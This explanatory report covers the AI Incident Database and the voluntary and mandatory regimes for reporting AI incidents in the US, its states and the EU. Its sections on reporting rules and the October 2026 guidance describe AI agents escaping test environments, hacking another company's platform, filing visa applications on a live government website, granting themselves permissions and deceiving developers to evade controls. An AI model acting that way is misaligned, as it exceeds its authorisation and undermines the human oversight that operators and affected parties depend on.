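# The AI Incident Database and the choice between voluntary collection and mandatory reporting of AI incidents

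## How the AI Incident Database collects and classifies incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public online catalogue of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Its editors work from news articles, court filings and other public documents that anyone may send in, and they group the documents by event. No law requires companies to contribute, and the editors can publish an entry about a company's product without the company's help.

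Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the database in late 2018, using aviation as his model. The airline industry records accidents and smaller mishaps in a shared database and studies them, a practice he partly credited for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI developers had no such record, and McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that they repeated one another's mistakes as a result. Someone designing a video recommender for children, for example, should be able to search past failures and find that YouTube Kids had recommended unsuitable videos (incident 1 in the database). He also borrowed an idea from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

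### History and organisation

McGregor built the database with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. For the first collection, two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied lists of links about AI failures. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, research assistant Sam Yoon took search terms from those links, read the promising results on the first three pages of Google and left out anything hypothetical.

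The database launched publicly in November 2020 with more than 1,000 articles on fewer than 100 incidents, by McGregor's count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 2025, where a report is one published account filed under an incident. The latest figures are from May 2026. McGregor (2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* put the number of incidents at 1,600. Entry numbers on the site are higher, but they are identifiers and don't show how many incidents there are.

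McGregor and his collaborators later founded a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which now runs the database. McGregor is its executive director, and it has a board of three. According to the database's *About* page, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, provides "substantial support", including several of the engineers; sponsors, grants and donations also help fund the work. The page lists only two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, who is the lead editor.

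### From news story to database entry

In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included entry 1695, about an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. A patient in Australia had agreed to its use at her first visit to a urologist, and the scribe falsely wrote that she took psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation published her story on 14 August under the headline "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated", and the database listed it on 18 September.

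The submitter enters the article's address, headline, author, date and full text on a web form, and marks it as a report of an incident or of a more general concern. The submission then waits in a queue for an editor. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor first searches for an existing entry, because a second article about the same event, or a lawsuit that follows from it, normally joins that entry as a further report. If the event is new, the editor asks whether something specific happened, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether anyone suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and whether the evidence is good enough.

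Most of this is easy to apply to the scribe case, which involved one appointment, one patient and one piece of software. The causal question is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (a "but-for" test). A human note-taker can also make mistakes, but this false statement came from the software. The harm question is slightly harder because an AI error that nobody relies on is usually not an incident under the guide, and neither is an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. The scribe's error, however, entered a patient's medical record.

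The editor then writes the entry. Its title begins "AI Medical Scribe Reportedly Added False Psychedelic-Mushroom Use Claim" and then gives the patient's name and country. The editor has removed the original headline's reference to devastation, identified the system and the harm, and added "reportedly" because the editors record what sources allege without investigating it themselves. The editor also adds a description of about 500 characters and a date, which should be the date of the event, or the date of the article only as a last resort.

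Four further fields record the system's developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor want a specific name paired with a general class wherever the source supports both. In their example, a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell contained AI-generated errors. Editors tag the incident "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP" and "Law firms". They may not guess from the firm's client list that OpenAI or any other company developed the system, so an entry can name the deployer without naming the developer.

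### Incidents, issues and variants

The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system happened to prevent the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. Incidents include malicious use as well as malfunction, so a fraud committed with a cloned voice qualifies even if the voice software worked as intended.

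The requirement that an incident involve an event caused trouble early. Two years after the launch, the review queue had filled with reports that described a danger but no particular harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports on facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. None described a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified, so the editors had no event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but the case might then have failed the but-for test, because the checkpoint's human guards would arguably do comparable harm without the system. The paper proposes a second category, the issue, for an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected. In a blog post, McGregor and colleagues gave plainer examples, including an article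 on how small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited on a real road.

Variants address the opposite problem, too many events. A variant is a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. If the checkpoint system had misidentified hundreds of people, a separate entry for each would have overwhelmed the editors. The paper proposed numbering each variant as a decimal of the original incident, after a prefix naming the database. The prefix was meant for a network of databases in many countries and companies. McGregor (2026) conceded in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this network has not formed as he hoped.

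Editors have some discretion in deciding whether an event is a variant or a new incident, and may open a new entry where a variant would hide distinct people, places or consequences. For example, incidents 1690 and 1697 involve police officers in Kansas and California who used the same company's licence-plate reader system to track women they knew. The two look much like variants of one another, but each has its own number and is counted separately in the total.

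### Three taxonomies

A list of entries is hard to analyse without labels, but McGregor decided at the start against one official set because the Partnership's members disagreed too much to support it. When Google released an image collection in 2018 to reduce bias in computer vision, the members could not agree to endorse it because they were divided over whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. The database therefore stores the plain facts of each report, such as author and date, and outside groups add their own taxonomies, which users can combine as search filters. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now has three, and each contributor is responsible for its own. The scribe case shows how they differ, though the labels suggested here are based on the published definitions and a working annotator might choose others.

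Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote the first and applied it in 2021 to every incident then in the database. It is meant for policymakers and focuses on what kind of harm took place and whether AI caused it. Annotators decide whether the event involved AI (they may answer "maybe"), whether they can link the technology directly and clearly to the outcome, and whether there was tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage. The false drug note would count as intangible harm with a clear link to AI. If a doctor had later refused the patient a treatment because of the note and her health had suffered, the harm would have become tangible.

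The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is for people who want to know what went wrong technically. Outsiders seldom learn this for certain, so Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, have experts infer the likely causes from public accounts. Annotators mark each label as known or potential, and keep the passage of text and the reasoning that support it. The scribe's goal, transcription, is known, but its technical failure is uncertain. The ABC's article suggests at one point that such software mishears and at another that this scribe made the claim up. An engineer would fix those two faults in different places, and annotators would record both as potential failures.

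The third set of labels comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which serves people looking for trends across the whole collection. A language model assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains. It also records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. In the scribe case, an AI caused the harm, unintentionally and after release. The model also rates severity using the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The patient's distress would register under psychological harm, and most of the other twelve would be rated negligible. The *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm and two other categories to an original ten based on CSET's work, so the earlier version had no separate category for her main injury.

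### Uncertain facts and disagreement between classifiers

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the fullest account of how well this works, the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and the labels people had given them. CSET labels existed for 214 incidents and Goals, Methods and Failures labels for 188, so about three-quarters of the collection lacked each set of labels.

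Editors constantly had trouble deciding which events to group as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some families lost their children to foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. The database files the scandal as a single incident, but it could also be filed as one incident per family. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to divide into incidents, because journalists often describe them as continuing operations without the detail an editor would need to separate one episode from another. Some harms may not appear at the level of the individual. Incident 348 concerns YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud videos most to viewers who already doubted the election, and it is hard to identify a particular person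 harmed by this.

Uncertain facts are a separate problem, and Paeth and colleagues divide them into two kinds. Some information exists but is unavailable to outsiders, such as a model's exact configuration. Other information is unavailable to anyone, because no one kept the logs or because the question is what would have happened without the AI. A legal duty to report could help with the first kind but would do little for the second. Such doubt is common. In an older set of labels on the AI Incident Database site, annotators recorded whether each of 100 incidents had caused harm or only nearly done so. They chose "unclear/unknown" for 44 of them, more than for either definite answer.

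Annotators also disagreed with one another. CSET refined its definitions and examples repeatedly, and this reduced the variation without removing it; Paeth and colleagues put part of the remainder down to the annotators' different cultures and personal experience. They give no score for it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) does, from a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same 10 incidents for ten kinds of harm. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

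κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The measure weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which is usually classed as "fair". They scored higher, at 0.56, when they sorted the incidents into the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act.

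Automation has changed the coverage most. In April 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reported the use of a language model to label the full database. In 2021 CSET's annotators had labelled every incident, but the database then grew faster than they could label it, and by 2024 each set of human labels covered only about a quarter of it. It is less certain whether the model's labels are as good as human ones. The pilot compared labels from eight models with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act tiers. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the baseline on every taxonomy. However, they tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, so the gain may be smaller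 on new incidents. A baseline of 0.31 is also low. The labels are good enough to find groups of similar incidents, but small year-to-year changes in average severity should carry little weight.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a method for matching a new report to incidents already in the database. This is the editor's first task, and the method would reduce the searching editors have to do.

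### What the yearly counts measure

The database grew by about 400 incidents between October 2025 and May 2026, roughly as many as it held at the end of 2022. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes three quantities: how often AI does harm each time someone uses it, how much people use it, and how likely an incident is to be noticed and reported. An increase in any of the three can raise the total, so the growth does not by itself show a surge in harm.

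Press attention determines much of what the database contains, because editors can only file what somebody has published. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language stories, rich countries, famous companies and spectacular events to be over-represented. McGregor (2021) acknowledged in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the early collection was also skewed because staff at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied many of the reports, which helped put Google, Facebook and Amazon among the most-reported companies.

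The yearly counts also depend on how much work the editors do. The site credits Atherton alone with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so a change in his working hours could alter a year's figures. Some events are also added years late. The article behind the Kansas licence-plate entry dates from October 2022, but the database listed it in September 2026. A count by date of entry would assign the case to the wrong year. Counting by date of event avoids this, but the totals for past years should be expected to keep growing as older cases are added.

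The amount of harm represented by each entry also varies. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 total presumably comes from three entries that each describe many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

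The main alternative to the database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor finds events in the news automatically, so it avoids the limits of a two-person editing team, but like the database, it still depends on what the press chooses to cover. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds a category of "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

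The database's counts can be checked directly for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly figures for these cars with the state's from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases of risk. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives an ordinary kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Differences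 in scope may explain part of the gap, since the database includes crashes outside California and cases involving Teslas under human supervision.

The mileage figures matter as much as the collisions because they are needed to calculate the rate of incidents. In the years for which mileage was available, the database's count of incidents was flat while the number per million miles drifted downward, though not by enough to rule out chance.

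The texts of the entries were more useful than the totals. From the reports alone, Abraham and colleagues could date Waymo's first incident in California to February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise to June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal to October 2023. The two Cruise dates fell close to breaks their statistical method had found in the monthly figures. Their prior knowledge of the industry's history must have helped them interpret the reports.

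## What governments require or invite companies to report

California requires companies to report collisions involving self-driving cars, but there is no federal equivalent for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped a test and entered someone else's systems. The existing measures are cybersecurity rules, voluntary guidance, a White House demand not backed by a statute, and state and European laws that cover only the most serious events.

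### CISA and cyber incidents

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government departments and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, defend their computers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to write a rule that will require many of those operators to report cyber incidents. An operator covered by the rule will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, counted from when it reasonably believes the incident occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. A hospital that pays a ransom the day after discovering an attack will therefore have to report the payment before its incident report is due.

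Nobody has to meet those deadlines yet. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version. Many commenters had asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule that fitted better with other federal requirements. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that it was still pending. Such a review can take up to 90 days, or until 30 December in this case, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Covington, 2026). Major federal rules also normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so even a rule published on 11 November would not take effect before January 2027.

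It is also unclear who will have to report. The statute applies to a "covered entity", which it defines as an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that also meets criteria CISA's director sets in the final rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026) calls this definition "broad and vague". An AI company could fall within the information technology sector, but it would have to report only if it also met the director's criteria.

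Even then, the rule would not cover most of the events in the AI Incident Database. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, companies would report when they "become victims of cybersecurity incidents". If software in an American hospital invented a patient's drug use, as the Australian medical scribe did, the hospital would have no cyber incident to report. The software would have had the hospital's permission to write in the record, and nobody would have broken in, stolen data or demanded a ransom. The same is true of a chatbot that encourages self-harm or an algorithm that wrongly accuses families of fraud.

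If an AI agent broke into the hospital's network, CIRCIA could require the hospital, as the victim, to report the incident to CISA. The company whose agent did it would not have to report under CIRCIA unless its own systems had also been compromised, even though it would probably know much more about why the agent acted as it did.

For now only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, under an older law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, they must report an incident within one hour of their security staff identifying it, including incidents on systems that contractors run for them. The law counts violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies" as incidents, as well as break-ins. An agency might therefore have to report that its own AI agent ignored the agency's security policy,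 even if no outsider was involved.

Any other organisation may report voluntarily through CISA's web portal. On 9 November 2026 CISA announced a more detailed form, on which organisations state whether the incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to describe the attacker's actions. An incident in which an AI agent hacked a company would fit this form reasonably well, but one in which an AI scribe made up a medical history would not.

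A company that fears publicity can ask CISA to treat its submission as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. If CISA agrees, the information is exempt from release under freedom-of-information law, and regulators and civil litigants may not use the submission itself against the company. The protection doesn't cover the same facts obtained from another source. It is also limited to information about critical infrastructure, so a company that reported an unrelated AI failure could not rely on it.

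### The October 2026 guidance on AI agents

CISA has since helped to write guidance that defines incidents by the AI system's behaviour. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, which it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to keep it on task and under human oversight. Those rules may be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

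"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, and the command does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies if someone deliberately planted a hidden trigger in the model.

The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts an outsider or moves a machine may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident. One of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model under test filed visa applications on a live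 government website, is probably a control incident only.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". This definition is broader in one respect than the AI Incident Database's definition of a near harm. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a built-in safeguard stops it, the database's editors would normally leave it out, while a company following the guidance could well record a near miss.

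The two definitions of an incident overlap only partly. A voice-cloning fraud belongs in the database but is not a control incident, because the software did what the fraudster told it to do. An agent that quietly gives itself extra permissions inside a company may be a control incident without harming anyone. The guidance does not require any effect on an outside party, although NSA (2026) described control incidents in its press release as actions "with real-world impacts".

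The last three practices for companies are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Companies are also meant to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause, which would produce much more detail than a news article. All of this is voluntary. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, and for now each company is to set its own criteria, so two companies could grade the same event differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, listed sharing incident information among areas for further work.

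### The White House's demand for disclosure

On 9 October, a week before the guidance, the White House took a much firmer line. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that President Trump had formed in late September, told AI companies to report any incident caused by their models immediately and to repair the damage without delay. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications prompted the order, which was the task force's first action.

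The legal basis for that obligation is weak. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A company might still comply under political pressure, because it wants government contracts or fears regulators in other fields.

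There was no settled reporting process either. In mid-October the force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design one. A month later he was still discussing standard protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. The item also describes a change of approach at a closed meeting in mid-November, where officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. The item is thin and inconsistent about the date of the meeting, so the details are uncertain. But it is consistent with Fischer and Presta's article of 30 November, which says that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

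### State and European laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law that binds AI developers directly. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

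The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

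A catastrophic risk is broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database are far below this threshold. Most escapes by AI agents also seem to be, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none so far has clearly met it. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials took the same view of the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

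SB 53 also directs the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot read them, but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Researchers could learn roughly how many incidents there were from these summaries, but perhaps not which company or model was involved.

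New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, but use essentially the same definition of an incident. A developer covered by all three laws will therefore have to report much the same small set of events, but sooner. Matias and Zhang respond to the New York law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) by arguing for independent reporting that covers more than the law does. They point to the hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026, and to a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. A developer may never learn what a freely downloaded model does on someone else's machine.

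The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines for developers that sign it, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

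The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is broader than California's definition, since one death or one case of unlawful discrimination can be enough. It is disputed whether the definition covers hacking that leads to none of these results. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may help settle the question.

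Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty would have had practical effect from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 for most such systems and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

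The table compares the channels as they stand in December 2026.

| Channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency reporting | Federal civilian agencies | Threat to information or systems, or breach of security policy | 1 hour | CISA | No | Yes |
| CISA's web form | Any organisation | Cyber incident | None | CISA | No, if CISA grants protection | Yes, voluntary |
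| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | Qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Anonymised summaries only | No |
| October 2026 guidance | Companies training or testing advanced agents | Control incident or near miss | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | If the company publishes | Yes, voluntary |
| White House demand | AI developers | Incident involving their models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, process unfinished | No stated rule | Announced, without a statute |
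| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if urgent | Anonymised summaries from 2027 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | Annual state reports | From 2027 |
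| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No public register | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 or 2 for some cases | National authorities | No public register | High-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |

### Two bills in Congress

Two House bills from June 2026 would create a federal channel designed for reporting AI incidents. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary reporting programme at NIST, which would consult CISA. H.R. 9477 would require companies to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. NIST is part of that department, so the bills differ mainly in whether companies must report. The seven-day deadline is about half as long as California's ordinary limit, but more than twice as long as New York's will be.

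Neither bill has created a working channel. NIST was still treating information sharing as future work at the start of November, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty at the end of that month. Both bills will lapse and need to be reintroduced if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

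## The arguments for voluntary, mandatory and combined reporting

Writers on AI incidents use "voluntary" to mean two different things. One is public collection, in which outsiders such as the AI Incident Database's editors gather incidents from the news and public submissions without needing the company's agreement. The other is voluntary reporting, in which a company, or someone who works there, chooses to tell a government body or a shared hub about an incident. Anthropic made a voluntary report in October when it told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications. If a journalist had discovered the applications and a reader had sent the article to the database, that would have been public collection.

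An argument for public collection of incidents doesn't necessarily support voluntary reporting by companies. Public collection doesn't depend on companies' willingness to take part. A promise of confidentiality may persuade a company to report to a government hub, but a public database can't keep reports confidential. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper, uses a separate term, "citizen reporting", for reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

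### The case for public collection

The main advantage of public collection is breadth. A legal duty to report works only if an identifiable company is responsible for the system, and some AI systems have no such company. Abraham and colleagues cite deepfake software, which programmers copied thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority existed to govern it. Nobody could now make its anonymous users report the frauds they commit with it, but the database can record any fraud that the press reports. Matias and Zhang describe a similar problem with downloadable AI agents, about half of which run in unconstrained environments by design.

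Public collection can also be fast, though this depends on the press. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day between event and report for deepfakes since 2021. The mean delay for self-driving cars was 170 days, far longer than the ten days California gives companies to report a collision. A few very late reports can raise a mean considerably, so the typical delay was probably shorter.

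Editors outside government also don't have an agency's reputation to protect. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make their agency look bad. However, an independent database lasts only as long as it has funding.

No one appears to argue that public collection can fully replace legal duties to report. McGregor calls the database's achievements "far from enough" and says he never meant it to be a solo endeavour. He also co-authored Abraham and colleagues' paper, which recommends extending the EU's duty to report serious incidents to incidents of every type. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say that public databases help find incidents that companies miss but do not replace companies' own monitoring. The dispute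 is over whether the law should compel companies to report incidents to the government and, if so, whether a voluntary system should come first.

### The case for voluntary reporting by companies

The most detailed proposal for a voluntary system comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask Congress to create an AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. Companies, researchers, civil-society groups and members of the public could send reports. The hub would accept hazards as well as incidents, so a developer could report a dangerous capability before anyone had misused it. The forms would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Contributors could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller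 access to other people's reports.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes much the same proposal. Robusto worked on both documents, so they are better read as one proposal than as two independent endorsements.

Both favour NIST partly because it does not regulate companies. Croxton and colleagues also consider CISA, since it already manages several reporting systems, but they see no reason to believe CISA has the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons.

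Wei and Heim explain that it matters who receives the reports because an agency can use them to prevent future failures or to hold someone responsible for past ones, and these aims often call for opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. The usual model for a system without blame is the US aviation scheme in which pilots and others report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

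A voluntary hub would also be cheaper and easier to set up. Croxton and colleagues estimate its cost at $10–25 million a year, while the CIRCIA programme, which has to write binding rules, received $73.9 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Congress would not first have to decide exactly which companies must report and which events count, a task CISA has been working on under CIRCIA since 2022.

Companies might not use a voluntary reporting system. Croxton and colleagues argue that they have reason to, because reporting builds public trust, earns favour with enforcement agencies and makes the whole field safer. These rewards seem most likely to prompt reports of minor incidents, or of ones that are about to become public anyway. A company whose product has contributed to a death could lose far more in court than it would gain in goodwill. Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would cooperate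 as airlines do, because the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models and training data.

Employees might report incidents that their employer would not, so both versions of the proposal would protect them from retaliation. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but this protection only helps if an employee knows about the incident and is willing to take a personal risk.

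Robusto also argues that voluntary reports would give Congress real cases to base later rules on. This is a reason to begin with a voluntary system, but the cases would be a skewed sample. If companies held back their worst incidents, rules based on the rest could overlook those incidents. Neither California nor the EU had a duty to report AI incidents in force in 2024, but both do now, so whether to start with voluntary reporting is mainly a question for Congress. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026), a co-author of the Federation's proposal, argues that this year's escapes from test environments are a reason for Congress to act. Thallam blames the escapes on faults in those environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime.

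### Legal liability and McGregor's advice

In his June 2026 note, McGregor attributes companies' silence mainly to the risk of lawsuits. Plaintiffs seeking damages must show harm, and a record of AI incidents is by definition a record of harm. They can demand to see such records through a process called discovery. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. A company that writes honest accounts of its AI failures may be preparing evidence against itself, so the companies best able to explain these failures are the most reluctant to document them.

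Hoefer writes that a candid report could reveal what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need these facts to prevent similar failures, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but it would not by itself help other companies learn from the incidents. It might also make it harder for an injured person to prove what the company knew.

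McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and to label the data as security incident data. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies broadly accept that this serves them as well as the public. Collecting data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits would be much harder politically. Once an agency had the staff and experience, it could extend the system to other harms. McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333, the House bill for a voluntary programme at NIST, because it would define a full range of incident terms while leaving companies free to choose whether to report.

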